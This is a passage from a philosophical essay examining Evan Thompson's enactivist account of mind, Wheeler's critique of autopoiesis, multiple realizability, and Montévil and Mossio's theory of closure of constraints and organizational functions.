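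Thompson's own theory also looks somewhat reductive. It makes autonomy and adaptivity necessary and sufficient for sense-making, which it treats as the basic mark of cognition. Neither condition uses a mental term, so together they resemble a definition of basic cognition in non-mental language. Thompson can answer that stating the conditions for something is different from translating the word for it. He also said in the same replies that he would now describe cognition as only one kind of sense-making, the kind directed at objects. Under that revision, he has not given non-mental conditions for cognition itself.

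Any conclusion about reduction leaves open which materials can support a mind. Someone could think both that mental terms are irreducible and that a silicon organism would have mental states.

### The mind as software

Thompson directs the charge of dualism at computationalism. Dennett wrote in 1991 that if you are the program running on your brain's computer, you could in principle survive the death of your body, as a program can survive the destruction of the computer that first ran it. Thompson calls this "informational dualism". On his reading, Dennett treats information as distinct from the matter that happens to express it, so that the information could exist before that matter and remain unaffected by it, even though Dennett does not believe in an immaterial soul. Thompson finds this Cartesian because it makes mental processes disembodied.

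Thompson makes the same charge against some accounts of genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins called genes "long strings of pure digital information", as if the rest of the cell were only hardware. Thompson objects that software and hardware are independent, whereas DNA and the rest of the cell produce and depend on each other. Dennett answered that the distinction is harmless when it only means that triplets of DNA units specify amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Thompson accepts this point about triplets but says it does not imply that DNA contains coded instructions for an organism's traits.

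His argument is good evidence that the software picture fits cells badly, but it does not count against functionalism in general. A camshaft, for example, has a functional role, but that role could not exist before any camshaft and then be installed in one. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) attributed the claim that embodiment is "essentially irrelevant" specifically to functionalism "in its extreme computational form". Dennett's remark about surviving death also concerns what makes someone the same person over time. A functionalist about pain need not accept it, because two people can share a type of mental state without being the same person.

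Enactivists should be careful with this charge, since they also distinguish a cell's lasting organization from the matter that passes through it. They can say that the organization is only a set of relations among actual processes, so nothing is left to reinstall once the processes stop, but functionalists can say the same about causal roles.

The charge also did not lead Thompson to reject artificial minds. When Dennett said that AI systems could in principle explore the world and devise their own categories, Thompson agreed, provided their designers made them autonomous in the enactivist sense.

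### Consciousness as a condition of knowledge

Thompson told Van Gulick that there was a much larger difference in the background. He said that teleofunctionalists and non-reductive physicalists deny "the transcendental status of consciousness". The phrase comes from phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded at the start of the twentieth century to study experience as we live through it. To understand how we see a cup, a phenomenologist begins with the experience of seeing it rather than with neurons. She notices that only one side is in view at a time, yet we see a whole cup, whose other sides would appear if we moved.

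A transcendental question takes something we have, such as knowledge of cups and brains, and asks what makes it possible. Thompson answers that every claim about what something is presupposes that the thing is given to us in experience, where "experience" includes thought. A neuroscientist can find the brain activity that goes with seeing a cup only because she sees and understands the scan. Consciousness is therefore not just one more object for science to describe, because every description already relies on it. Schlicht (2011) explains in *Editorial* that Thompson still wants a natural science of the mind, but one in which phenomenology and neuroscience inform each other and neither replaces the other.

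This explains why Thompson thinks functionalists leave something out even when their explanations are coherent. He had earlier quoted Varela's complaint that functionalist accounts, though coherent, suffer from "alienation from human life". Thompson and Varela's remedy was to include careful first-person descriptions in the evidence.

Autopoiesis alone does not provide this remedy. Thompson (2011), in *Philosophy Today*, called autopoiesis an organizational property and acknowledged that the theory does not necessarily avoid "this objectifying attitude" towards life. A biologist can describe a self-producing network entirely from outside, and a functionalist would use the same description. If the transcendental argument is Thompson's deepest reason for rejecting functionalism, that reason comes from phenomenology, not from the theory of autopoiesis.

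However, consciousness could be a condition of all knowledge and also be a causal role. An optician needs her eyes to examine an eye, but eyes are still optical organs. Thompson could reply that the optician might use a camera instead, whereas nobody can study anything without experience. That difference shows that consciousness is unavoidable for anyone who studies it, but not that it cannot also be a causal role. To rule that out, he needs his further claim that the transcendental standpoint should change our concept of nature. He acknowledged in his reply to Dan Zahavi that he could not treat the matter properly there.

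If the argument succeeds, it separates enactivism from every form of functionalism that offers a complete account of consciousness from the outside. But it would count equally against an identity theory that equated consciousness with activity in carbon-based neurons, so it gives no reason to prefer one material to another.

Another of Thompson's arguments from phenomenology brings him closer to functionalism. He argues that we can pick out objects in space only because we feel our own bodies move. If so, a zombie, an imaginary being without experience, could not have all our perceptual abilities. Thompson describes this as a claim about "the functional role consciousness plays in perception". He conceded to the philosopher Charles Siewert that he had not fully demonstrated the claim. If it is true, anything that perceived as we do would have bodily experience, whatever it was made of. Many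 functionalists would welcome that conclusion, though it does not make experience identical with a causal role.

### Jonas on life and concern

Hans Jonas, who applied phenomenology to biology, wrote that "life can be known only by life". Thompson reads this too as a transcendental claim. An observer who had never needed anything could record the position of every molecule in a pond, including those in each bacterium, yet might have no reason to see a changing collection of molecules as one thing that keeps itself going. According to Thompson, we can recognize this pattern because we embody it ourselves.

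This seems too strong as a claim about organization. A machine that was not alive could carry out the enactivists' procedure for finding operational closure. Being alive might still help us recognize that something is at stake for the bacterium. Albert Newen, another commentator, complained that Thompson had not separated this kind of empathic knowledge from knowledge in general. Thompson replied that he meant recognition of the pattern itself, but the procedure seems to provide that recognition without empathy. Jonas's claim is about who can know life, and even if he is right, a living being with an unfamiliar chemistry could know it too.

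Jonas' argument about metabolism is more directly relevant. Unlike a stone, an organism must keep exchanging matter to go on existing, and can fail to, so events can be good or bad for it. Jonas wrote that "we impute concern" to such an entity, and that its minimum concern is to carry on being. He thought that without this constant self-construction, the system would have no point of view from which anything mattered to it. Spinoza had already described things as striving to persist, but Jonas thought that organisms never strive merely to preserve themselves.

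A candle flame also lasts only by replacing its matter, but few people would say that it is concerned about going out. Jonas could exclude the flame as he excluded waves, which he thought had no reality beyond the smaller events that compose them. Thompson disagrees about waves, and follows Merleau-Ponty in thinking that even physical forms can be more than the sum of their parts. He says instead that a wave or a soap bubble does not make sense of anything because it does not regulate its exchanges with its surroundings in relation to norms. This would exclude the flame too, but then concern depends on adaptivity as well as on the replacement of matter, and adaptivity is a causal pattern.

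The word "impute" is also a problem because it can suggest that the concern is something observers attribute to the organism, which is how Maturana regarded purposes. Thompson needs the concern to belong to the organism whether or not anyone attributes it.

If Jonas is right, most functionalists are mistaken, because they would grant a mind to a system that never has to keep itself going. This objection doesn't apply to Gonçalves, who already requires self-production. The argument isn't limited to carbon-based systems, since anything that had to keep rebuilding itself could have the same concern. It also doesn't show that living things are conscious. Thompson calls their inwardness a precursor to subjectivity, and says that he has not shown how to get from one to the other.

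## Whether autonomy requires molecular self-production

Jonas thought that nothing could matter to a system that did not keep rebuilding itself. Thompson's definition of basic cognition in *Mind in Life*, however, requires only autonomy and adaptivity, and Thompson presents autopoiesis as the simplest example of autonomy. Michael Wheeler, one of the book's commentators, asked what a theory of mind needs autopoiesis for.

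### Wheeler's argument that materiality is dispensable

Thompson counts immune systems, nervous systems, insect colonies and animal societies as autonomous, although none of them is autopoietic. In *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, Wheeler (2011) explains how they differ from autopoietic systems by comparing each system's boundary with its surroundings and the domain in which it exists as a unit. A cell's boundary is its membrane and its domain is biochemistry, so both are material. A nervous system links sensing to movement, so its boundary and domain belong to behaviour and intentional action. An insect colony's boundary and domain are social and territorial.

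Wheeler concludes that "autopoiesis is autonomy plus materiality". To be autopoietic, an autonomous system must also make its own physical boundary and exist as a physical unit. Nervous systems do not meet these extra requirements, yet they are the clearest case of a system that supports cognition. Mind therefore does not seem to need the materiality of the cell. Autonomy already provides a self-producing unity that interacts with its surroundings, and adaptivity makes some interactions better for that unity than others. Wheeler can't see what a material boundary would add to the explanation.

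Thompson's claim in his book that minimal autonomy requires macromolecules organized "in the autopoietic way" seems to conflict with this reading. If all autonomy required this, nervous systems would not be autonomous and, by his definition, could not support cognition. Wheeler suggested that Thompson meant only the simplest biological form of autonomy. Thompson confirmed this, explaining that he had been arguing against Dennett that replicating molecules such as DNA are not agents.

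A defender of autopoiesis could still point out that nervous systems consist of cells, so every creature with its own perspective on the world has something autopoietic at its centre. In response, Wheeler imagines organisms whose smallest building blocks are autonomous but not autopoietic. Such organisms could also be adaptive, and would then meet Thompson's definition of cognition. Wheeler is right about the definition, but he simply stipulates that the building blocks are autonomous. A thought experiment can't settle whether anything could be autonomous without molecular self-production somewhere in its make-up, because that depends on what is physically possible.

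### A robot without living parts

Wheeler also imagines a robot that makes sense of its surroundings although none of its parts is autopoietic. The robot has cognition by Thompson's definition, but it is less clear whether it has purposes of its own. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that adaptivity must rest on autopoiesis, because otherwise an observer merely attributes sense-making to the system. Wheeler takes Thompson to agree. If so, the robot's purposes, like a corkscrew's, are extrinsic.

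Wheeler thinks Thompson's theory allows for a cognitive system with only extrinsic purposes. This reading seems too permissive. Enactivists define sense-making by norms the system itself sets up, so a robot whose norms all came from its designers would not make sense of anything. If autopoiesis is necessary for having purposes of one's own, the robot Wheeler describes is impossible.

Wheeler sees more trouble in a system that combines a living being with a device, as Otto and his notebook might form. The living part has immanent purposes and the device has extrinsic ones, so the whole would have a hybrid of the two. Defenders of the extended mind face a similar problem about meaning, because the words in a notebook get their meaning from people. They can reply that some parts of a mind may get their meaning this way as long as other parts do not. Wheeler thinks enactivists cannot give a similar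 reply about purposes. On their view, norms come from the activity of the whole system, so it makes no sense to assign different kinds of purpose to different parts.

Enactivists could avoid the problem by accepting that autonomy is enough for immanent purpose. Wheeler gives them a reason to accept this. The parts of Kant's natural purposes produce one another, and the processes of any autonomous system depend on one another in the same way. The parts need not be material, since a rank in a dominance hierarchy can be part of an animal society. But if enactivists accept that autonomy is enough, autopoiesis plays an even smaller role in their theory of mind.

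Wheeler thinks that making autopoiesis necessary for all autonomy would not help, because life and cognition would then be the same thing. He finds this uncomfortably close to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. He would rather connect life and mind through representation. When cells make proteins, they match triplets of RNA units to amino acids, and the matching is arbitrary, in that physically different molecules could have played the same informational role. Wheeler suggests that brain states represent actions in a similar way. This account builds in multiple realizability and allows for living things without minds.

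### Thompson's reply

Thompson answered by setting out his position in seven theses:

1. Autopoiesis and adaptivity are each necessary for life, and together they are sufficient.
2. Autonomy and adaptivity are each necessary for immanent purposiveness and sense-making, and together they are sufficient.
3. Sense-making is cognition in a wide sense of the word.
4. Autopoiesis is the paradigm of autonomy, because it is the simplest case and the best understood.
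5. Autopoiesis and adaptivity are therefore together sufficient for immanent purposiveness and sense-making.
6. Every living system is therefore a cognitive system.
7. Cognition is therefore necessary for life.

It follows that there is mind wherever there is life. The converse does not follow, because sense-making requires autonomy, and the theses do not make autopoiesis necessary for autonomy. Thompson also adopts the solution Wheeler described. A robot that really was autonomous and adaptive would have purposes of its own, and a hybrid of living body and device could have them too. As Wheeler predicted, this leaves autopoiesis out of the definition of mind. If mind requires autopoiesis, that must be because nothing else can make a system autonomous.

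Thompson rejected the formula "autonomy plus materiality". In his view, an autonomous system is autopoietic when its processes are molecular transformations, including those that make its boundary. A molecule that enters a cell becomes part of the autopoietic system only if it joins the cell's network of mutually sustaining reactions. The boundary that matters therefore separates processes that belong to the network from those that do not, wherever they are.

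This improves on Wheeler's description but does not yet answer his argument, because he could replace "material boundary" with "molecular transformation" and again point out that nervous systems are autonomous without being autopoietic.

Thompson's better answer is that a system can depend on autopoietic components without being autopoietic itself. Nervous systems consist of nerve and glial cells, which are autopoietic, and insect colonies consist of insects, which are made of autopoietic cells. He says these systems depend "constitutively" on autopoiesis, meaning that it occurs in their parts and is not just an outside condition. Wheeler's examples therefore show that an autonomous system need not be autopoietic, but not that it could exist without autopoietic parts. Thompson adds that every autonomous system we know of has such parts. This is weak evidence that they are necessary, because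 all his biological examples come from the same history of cellular life.

### Multiple realizability and compositional plasticity

Thompson also doubted that the nervous system's material is dispensable. Neurons produce their electrical signals by chemical means, and the nervous system relies on exchanging molecules with the immune and endocrine systems. He expected Wheeler to reply that a structure made of different material could perform the same cognitive functions. That would be a claim of multiple realizability, which Thompson, following the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, treated as an empirical hypothesis that could well be false.

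His example is a watch. An analogue watch, a digital watch and a sundial tell the time by different mechanisms with different causal properties, so being a watch is multiply realizable. A difference in material alone is not enough for multiple realizability. A steel copy of a brass gear train would work in the same way as the original, and Thompson calls this compositional plasticity. He applies the distinction to an artificial nervous system. If its artificial neurons worked by the same electrical properties as biological neurons, it would not realize its functional states in a relevantly different way.

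Thompson then states two hypotheses. The multiple realizability hypothesis is that systems with different causal properties can realize the nervous system's cognitive functions. The embodied hypothesis is that only systems with the causal properties of the biological nervous system can. Even the embodied hypothesis allows for artificial neurons, though it is unclear how closely they would have to match ours. Thompson's example mentions only electrical properties. But if the exchange of molecules with the immune and endocrine systems matters as much as he says, a purely electrical copy would lack some of the relevant causal properties.

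The sundial is a questionable example. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), Shapiro and Thomas Polger deny that even an hourglass is a way of realizing a watch, because it is not "watch-like" enough. They also deny that two analogue watches are different realizations merely because one has a slightly longer minute hand. On their account, two types of thing multiply realize a kind if they meet four conditions:

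- One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another system puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them are among those that made them count as the same.
- The difference between them is more than the usual variation within the kind.

Digital and analogue watches meet these conditions, because they differ in how they do the very thing that makes them both watches.

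Anyone who offers an artificial system as a counterexample to Thompson must therefore show that the system is really autonomous, not just similar to an organism, and that it achieves its autonomy by a mechanism that differs from autopoiesis in relevant ways. A cell whose membrane contained unfamiliar molecules might not meet the second condition, because its mechanism might be the same as that of our cells in every relevant way.

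Thompson says that deciding between his two hypotheses requires empirical evidence, not just conceptual analysis. But the evidence could refute the embodied hypothesis more easily than establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes multiple realization, which actually occurs, from multiple realizability, which only has to be possible and which philosophers illustrate with imagined cases such as silicon androids. The embodied hypothesis is a claim about what is possible, so a single artificial system that worked differently would refute it. Surveying existing animals could not prove it, so its defenders also need a general reason to think that other mechanisms would fail.

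### Three criteria of agency

Thompson offers the beginnings of such a reason for autonomy, though he admits to "being unsure" whether an autonomous system could do without autopoietic parts. He found it conceivable that engineers could bypass the cell and build a robot whose sensing and moving formed a closed, adaptive loop. To be genuinely autonomous, this robot would have to meet three criteria of agency, which he took from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde:

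- **Individuality:** the robot would have to keep bringing about its own existence in challenging thermodynamic conditions. The organization of its network, and not its outer casing, would make it an individual.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it would have to be the active source of its interactions, using its own internal activity to adjust how it and its surroundings affect each other. A gliding bird, for instance, adjusts itself to make use of the wind, but the wind does not adjust itself to make use of the bird.
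- **Normativity:** its own activity would have to generate the norms by which those interactions go well or badly.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger shows how demanding these criteria are. It changes course when its battery runs low, so it arguably has a little interactional asymmetry. But it can sit in a cupboard for months with a flat battery and remain the same machine, and its designers chose the battery level at which it turns back. Thompson said in 2011 that no existing robot met the criteria, not even the "Creatures" built by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

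Thompson also thought it reasonable to doubt that any robot could meet these requirements without autopoietic parts. Drawing on work by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, he argued that the robot would have to maintain and regulate its loop of sensing and moving. It would also have to produce its own sensors, its effectors (the parts that act on the world) and the adaptive mechanism that connects them. He found it hard to see how it could do all this without something like a metabolism, and Jonas's view of life led him to the same conclusion. If this is right, life is necessary for mind as well as sufficient for it. Wheeler had objected to equating life and mind, but Thompson was willing to "bite the bullet" and equate them, except that he was unsure whether autonomy requires autopoiesis.

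He did not require the robot's metabolism to use the same organic materials as cells on Earth. Autonomy would then be compositionally plastic but not multiply realizable, meaning that it would require an autopoietic mechanism, though that mechanism could use an unfamiliar chemistry.

This argument is stronger against a robot built with finished sensors and motors than against a machine that continually makes its own parts by some unfamiliar process. Such a process might count as "something like a metabolism" or as an alternative to one, and Thompson does not specify how close the resemblance has to be.

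### Restricted functionalism or a rejection of it

If Thompson's doubts are correct, autonomy is not multiply realizable. Multiple realizability was a main reason for preferring functionalism to the identity theory, but a functionalist does not have to hold that any material could realize a mind. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, note that functionalist theories differ in how much they imply about what realizes a mind. Computational theories imply the least. Teleofunctionalist theories imply more, because a full history of selection could hardly leave out the organism's physical structure. A functionalist theory of autonomy could restrict the possible materials even further.

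Whether Thompson's position is functionalist depends on why he thinks autonomy requires autopoietic parts. He argues that an autonomous robot would have to produce and regulate its own sensors and effectors, and he can't see how anything but autopoietic parts could do this. He is requiring that a job be done, so his reason would no longer apply if someone built a different mechanism that did it. To reject functionalism, he would have to deny that the resulting machine had a mind even though its processes stood in all the right causal relations.

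An identity theorist could instead say that if only one kind of mechanism can make a system autonomous, then being autonomous just is having that mechanism, as water is H₂O. Polger and Shapiro defend a limited identity theory of this sort for some psychological capacities. But the mechanism here would be autopoiesis, an organization that different chemistries might support, so even the identity theorist would be equating autonomy with a pattern of production rather than with a particular set of chemical elements.

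Thompson's answer to Wheeler is therefore best read as a restricted functionalism about autonomy, although he would not accept the label. His stronger reasons for rejecting functionalism are the phenomenological ones he gave to Van Gulick, and his answer to Wheeler adds nothing to them.

### Thompson's view since 2011

The question was still open eleven years later in Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), which treats autonomous sense-making as necessary and sufficient for cognition. Thompson defines an autonomous system as operationally closed and precarious, as he and Di Paolo had done in 2014, and this definition does not mention molecules either. He calls adaptive autopoiesis "the minimal molecular instance" of adaptive autonomy, which allows for non-molecular instances. He also says that autopoietic systems can have "a wide variety of physicochemical structures".

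The paper is mainly about feeling. Thompson argues that there is a gap between responding to what is good or bad for an organism, as bacteria do, and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. He does not try to decide whether only organisms can feel, because he says he would then have to consider artificial entities, such as robots, that are not "organizationally or functionally equivalent" to organisms at a sufficiently fine grain. This wording suggests that he would treat an equivalent robot as a different case, though he does not say that it would feel anything.

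Thompson was unsure in 2011 whether only life has mind, but he has since taken a side. In the UBC Department of Philosophy's *Dr. Evan Thompson on the ideas that shape his research*, an interview about honours that included the 2026 Mind–Matter Prize, he said he was starting a book with the philosopher Alva Noë, titled *Only Life: AI and the Mismeasure of Mind*. He said it "argues that only life has mind". He did not give the argument there, and he still described whether artificial systems can have minds of their own as one of his main research questions for the next year.

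If Thompson still defines life as autopoiesis plus adaptivity, the new thesis allows an artificial organism with an unfamiliar chemistry to have a mind. It rules out a mind in any machine without autopoietic parts, even one that met all three criteria of agency. Thompson would therefore have to show that no such machine could meet the criteria, which would be consistent with a restricted functionalism. If he argued instead that meeting the criteria is not enough for a mind, he would have to give up the definition of cognition that he defended against Wheeler.

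## Closure of constraints and the organizational theory of biological autonomy

Thompson expected an autonomous robot to need "something like a metabolism". Alvaro Moreno's group of philosophers and theoretical biologists at the University of the Basque Country has tried to define what a metabolism does. Gambarotto and Mossio count the group's theory and enactivism as two branches of one theory of autonomy. Moreno's branch explains how a set of parts can maintain itself. Enactivists mostly presuppose that organisms do this, and use it to explain behaviour and cognition. So if Moreno's group has found a limit on which materials can maintain themselves, the same limit applies to enactivist minds.

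Both branches descend from Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, but Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, thought the theory had left its central notion, closure, too vague. Organisms are open to energy and matter, yet their organization is closed. Maturana and Varela did not explain how both can be true, or which parts have to depend on one another. Almost any causal circle could then count as closure, including the water cycle, which nobody thinks is alive.

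### How work and constraints make each other possible

Energy does work only when a constraint channels its release, and constraints take work to make. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) summarizes this as "No Constraints, No Work. No Work, No Constraints." For example, hot gas in an engine's cylinder pushes the piston because the walls, which are a constraint, stop it from expanding in other directions. Without the walls, the gas would release the same energy but wouldn't drive the piston. Making the walls also took work.

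In 2000 the biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that a cell uses the work that its constraints make possible to rebuild those same constraints. An engine's cylinder is also a constraint, but it comes from a factory, and the engine does nothing to make or repair it. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) took up this work-constraint cycle in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, quoting Kauffman's formula, "work begets constraints begets work". They thought it added something that autopoiesis lacked, because it described how Maturana and Varela's circle of components producing components meets its own energy needs.

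Montévil and Mossio turned the idea into a definition. Suppose that a process turns A into B, and let τ be the timescale on which it does so. A structure C is a constraint on the process at τ if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At τ, the process has a different result, as far as B is concerned, when C acts on it than when C does not.
2. At τ, the process leaves unchanged those aspects of C that make the difference.

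Blood vessels meet both conditions. They bring oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body, and their network keeps its shape while the oxygen travels from the lungs. An enzyme also meets the conditions, because it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it in its original form. It is a constraint only at the timescale of the reaction, since on a shorter timescale it changes by binding to the molecule it acts on, and on a longer one it decays.

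A timescale here is the pace of a process, not its total duration. A bacterium might digest lactose for as long as the supply lasts, but the relevant timescale for its enzyme lactase is the time the enzyme takes to digest a given quantity.

According to the second condition, a constraint steers a flow of energy or matter without adding to it. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart meets this condition even though it sets the blood in motion, because the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's cells, which the beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its fibres and of the tissue that conducts its electrical signals. That architecture is approximately the same after a beat as before.

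### Dependence and closure

Constraints wear out, so something has to renew them. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, a constraint C₁, acting at timescale τ₁, depends on a constraint C₂ when C₂, acting at another timescale τ₂, constrains a process that produces the aspects of C₁ that it needs to act as a constraint. An enzyme depends in this way on ribosomes, which build proteins, and on the messenger RNA that specifies the order of the enzyme's amino acids. The ribosomes read the RNA without consuming it, so both constrain the production of the enzyme.

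The dependence is direct if no later process at τ₂ contributes to the same aspect of C₁. In cells with a nucleus, other proteins finish shaping an enzyme after the ribosomes have built it. The enzyme's shape therefore depends directly on those proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA.

A set of constraints is closed when:

1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set;
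2. for each constraint in the set, at least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. nobody could divide the set into two sets that are each closed.

The last condition excludes the pair of bacteria in different oceans, which the bare definition of operational closure included. The requirement of direct dependence also excludes some looser partnerships. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everyone relies on the hunters, but the cooks' work comes between the hunt and the meal, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. The group would then not be a single closed system, even though its members need one another. An enactivist who adopted this definition would have to reconsider Thompson's view that animal societies are autonomous.

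### Three constraints in a bacterium

A much simplified model of a bacterium might include only three constraints: the ribosomes, the membrane and one enzyme, which carries out the last step in making the membrane's lipids. The enzyme depends on the ribosomes to build it. The membrane depends on the enzyme for new lipids, without which it would deteriorate. The ribosomes depend on the membrane to keep together the proteins and RNA that assemble into new ribosomes. Each constraint depends directly on one of the others and supports the other, and removing any of them would break this circle of dependence, so the set is closed.

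The enzyme finishes a lipid faster than a ribosome builds an enzyme, and a ribosome builds an enzyme faster than a new ribosome assembles. If we call these three timescales τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, from fastest to slowest, the ring looks like this:

| Constraint | What it channels | Acts at | What renews it | Renewal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | The last step in making a lipid | τ₁ | Ribosomes | τ₂ |
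| Ribosomes | The building of an enzyme | τ₂ | Membrane | τ₃ |
| Membrane | The assembly of new ribosomes | τ₃ | Enzyme | τ₁ |

Subtracting the timescale of renewal from the timescale of action gives τ₁ − τ₂ for the enzyme, τ₂ − τ₃ for the ribosomes and τ₃ − τ₁ for the membrane. These differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative or all positive. Here the first two are negative and the last is positive. Montévil and Mossio conclude that any closed system must contain both kinds of dependence. The enzyme can rely on the ribosomes because they hardly change while it works. The membrane has to rely on something faster than itself, which is possible only if the enzyme works steadily. In an adult mammal, the timescales range from a fraction of a second, for fast neural and mechanical events, to a substantial part of the animal's life, for the upkeep of bone.

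A real cell has many overlapping rings. Suppose we add a transporter, a membrane protein that lets amino acids in. It depends directly on the membrane, which holds it in position, and it indirectly helps produce the enzyme by letting in the amino acids that the ribosomes then use. That is enough to make it part of the closed set. The amino acids are not part of the set, because the cell uses them up. A rock that shelters the bacterium from a current is a constraint, but it is not part of the set either, because the bacterium does nothing to renew it.

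*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) keeps this picture and describes closure as a fixed-point condition. A fixed point is something that an operation turns into itself. In the bacterium, the operation is one round of renewal. If we start with ribosomes, enzyme and membrane, and let the processes they channel rebuild whatever they can, we get ribosomes, enzyme and membrane again. A drug that disabled every copy of the enzyme would destroy the fixed point. The membrane would break down first, then the supply of new ribosomes would stop, and eventually the whole set would be lost.

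### Why a candle flame fails the test

A candle flame meets the criterion for operational closure, even when the word "molecular" is added. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) counts candles, tornadoes and the water cycle as closed networks of processes, but notes that they do not necessarily have closure of constraints.

The wick is a constraint, because it draws up melted wax and keeps its form from one moment to the next, but the flame burns the wick away instead of renewing it. The flame's heat does renew the supply of wax vapour, but it is not a constraint by Montévil and Mossio's definition, because it loses energy to the wax and a different process replaces that energy. The air current that brings in oxygen is also part of the flow rather than a constraint on it. This leaves at most the overall pattern of the flame, which has no other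 constraint to depend on.

A hurricane is a harder case. Its overall pattern steers the air within it, and the air keeps the pattern going, but the storm does not make the warm sea that feeds it. If the pattern is a single constraint, the hurricane lacks closure for the same reason as the flame. A hurricane might instead have several distinct patterns that sustain one another, but they would achieve closure only if each kept its form while steering the air and each renewed another. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call closure outside biology "highly unlikely", but they also say it remains controversial whether self-organizing physical systems have some simpler kind of self-determination.

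*Life as Plasmas* (2026) uses closure to mark the step "from a flame to a cell". Closure does distinguish a cell from a flame, but autocatalytic networks, which passed the earlier test along with the flame, have closure too. Each catalyst in such a network is a constraint that depends on another, and *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* ascribes closure of constraints to all such networks. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is enough to make something a biological system. Gambarotto and Mossio say it is not enough for autonomy, because an autonomous system must also regulate itself when conditions change and act on its surroundings in ways that help to maintain the system.

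Moreno and colleagues contrast a candle flame with a cell. The flame can recover from a small puff of air, but only in the sense that a tree bent by the wind springs back. A cell uses energy to move ions across its membrane against their natural direction of flow, because water pressure would otherwise endanger it. This requires a specialized subsystem that the rest of the cell maintains. Autonomy in their sense is therefore close to autopoiesis with Di Paolo's addition of adaptivity.

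### An organizational account of function

The theory also gives a new answer to the old question of what makes pumping blood the function of the heart. Most teleofunctionalists favour the selectionist answer that hearts have this function because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that a function defined this way implies nothing about what the heart contributes now. The main alternative is to define a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. This definition concerns the present but is too broad, because the movements of air in a hurricane also contribute to a larger pattern and nobody thinks the air has a function.

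Their own account combines the two ideas. A trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization;
2. the organization helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system produces several distinct structures, each of which contributes to its maintenance in a different way.

The heart maintains the body by circulating blood, and the body maintains the heart. We can therefore explain why the heart is there by what it does, as the selectionists wanted, but without appealing to anything before the animal's own lifetime. This mutual dependence also supplies a norm. A heart ought to pump, in the sense that the organization it depends on would otherwise cease to exist.

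In 2009, Mossio and colleagues used "closure" more loosely than Montévil and Mossio did in 2015. They accepted that a flame is closed, but denied that its parts have functions because they held that functions also require distinct structures. In the later theory, this requirement is largely part of closure, because a closed set must contain more than one constraint, and to perform a function is to act as a constraint within such a set.

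Oxygen and gravity help maintain us, but we don't produce them, so on this account they are useful rather than functional. A heart that the body still maintains but that has stopped pumping properly is dysfunctional. A trait that no longer does what it was selected for has lost its function, although a selectionist would say it still has one. Not every function is vital. Blind people survive, but a sighted person relies on her eyes to find food and move around, and the eyes' function is relative to that way of living.

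More surprisingly, Mossio and colleagues allow that even the heart's noise might have a secondary function, because doctors use it in diagnosis and so help keep the patient, and her heart, alive. Noses could similarly have the function of supporting glasses. This is less odd if the system we are describing includes medicine and opticians, but it means a part's functions depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Reproductive organs pose a different problem, since they do little to maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues sketch a reply but think the issue needs a paper of its own.

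### Functionalism with intrinsic functions

Thompson objected to functions that come from outside the organism, but organizational functions arise within it. Gambarotto and Mossio explain that an artefact's effects account for its existence because someone makes it for those effects. In an organism, the membrane's effects contribute to its existence through the system itself, so no user, designer or ancestor has to give the membrane its function.

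The account also doesn't tie functions to particular materials, which functionalists like. None of its three conditions for a function refers to a substance. The definition of a constraint goes further, since only the aspects of C that affect the process have to persist, and C's other properties can be anything. Mossio and colleagues even describe something like multiple realizability within one body. They note that when a part of the brain fails, physically different parts can often take over and support the same capacity.

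Still, this functionalism would be stricter than the usual kind. If surgeons replaced a patient's heart with a steel pump that moved her blood in exactly the same way, a functionalist who looked only at the pump's effects on the circulation would say that it plays the heart's role. Under the 2009 conditions, the pump is useful to the patient, as oxygen is, but it has no function in her body, because her body neither made it nor maintains it. (Mossio and colleagues left artefacts for later work, so they might add something here.) The pump would have a function, even though it is steel, if her body could somehow grow it and keep it in repair. The organizational account includes a part's production in its role, and being produced by a system is as much a causal matter as pumping is.

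So far this is functionalism about life, not the mind. Extending it to the mind would require a further premise, for instance that a pain is a constraint in a closed organization. That premise is not absurd. Gambarotto and Mossio mention research in Varela's tradition that looks for self-maintaining networks of activity in the brain. If a pattern of neural activity channelled other activity that in turn sustained it, a theorist could identify a mental state by what the pattern contributes to the network. This would be a functionalism about mental states whose functions are intrinsic to the organism. But nobody has shown that pains and beliefs can be identified in this way, and closure in the body's metabolism does not imply closure in the brain.

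A functionalist can accept that the roles in an organism change over time, though this feature of the theory may seem to conflict with any functionalism. Montévil and Mossio say that organisms' constraints may reorganize unpredictably as organisms develop and evolve. Moreno and colleagues had already written that an organism's identity should be open to "becoming" rather than a fixed point. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* keeps the fixed point but treats history as a second level of the problem, at which the space of possibilities itself changes. If that space changes, nobody could write down in advance a complete list of the roles in an organism, as Lewis's method seems to require for mental states, but different lists could apply at different times. The organism keeps closure throughout, because the definition of closure doesn't specify which constraints must be in the set.

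### The case for material limits

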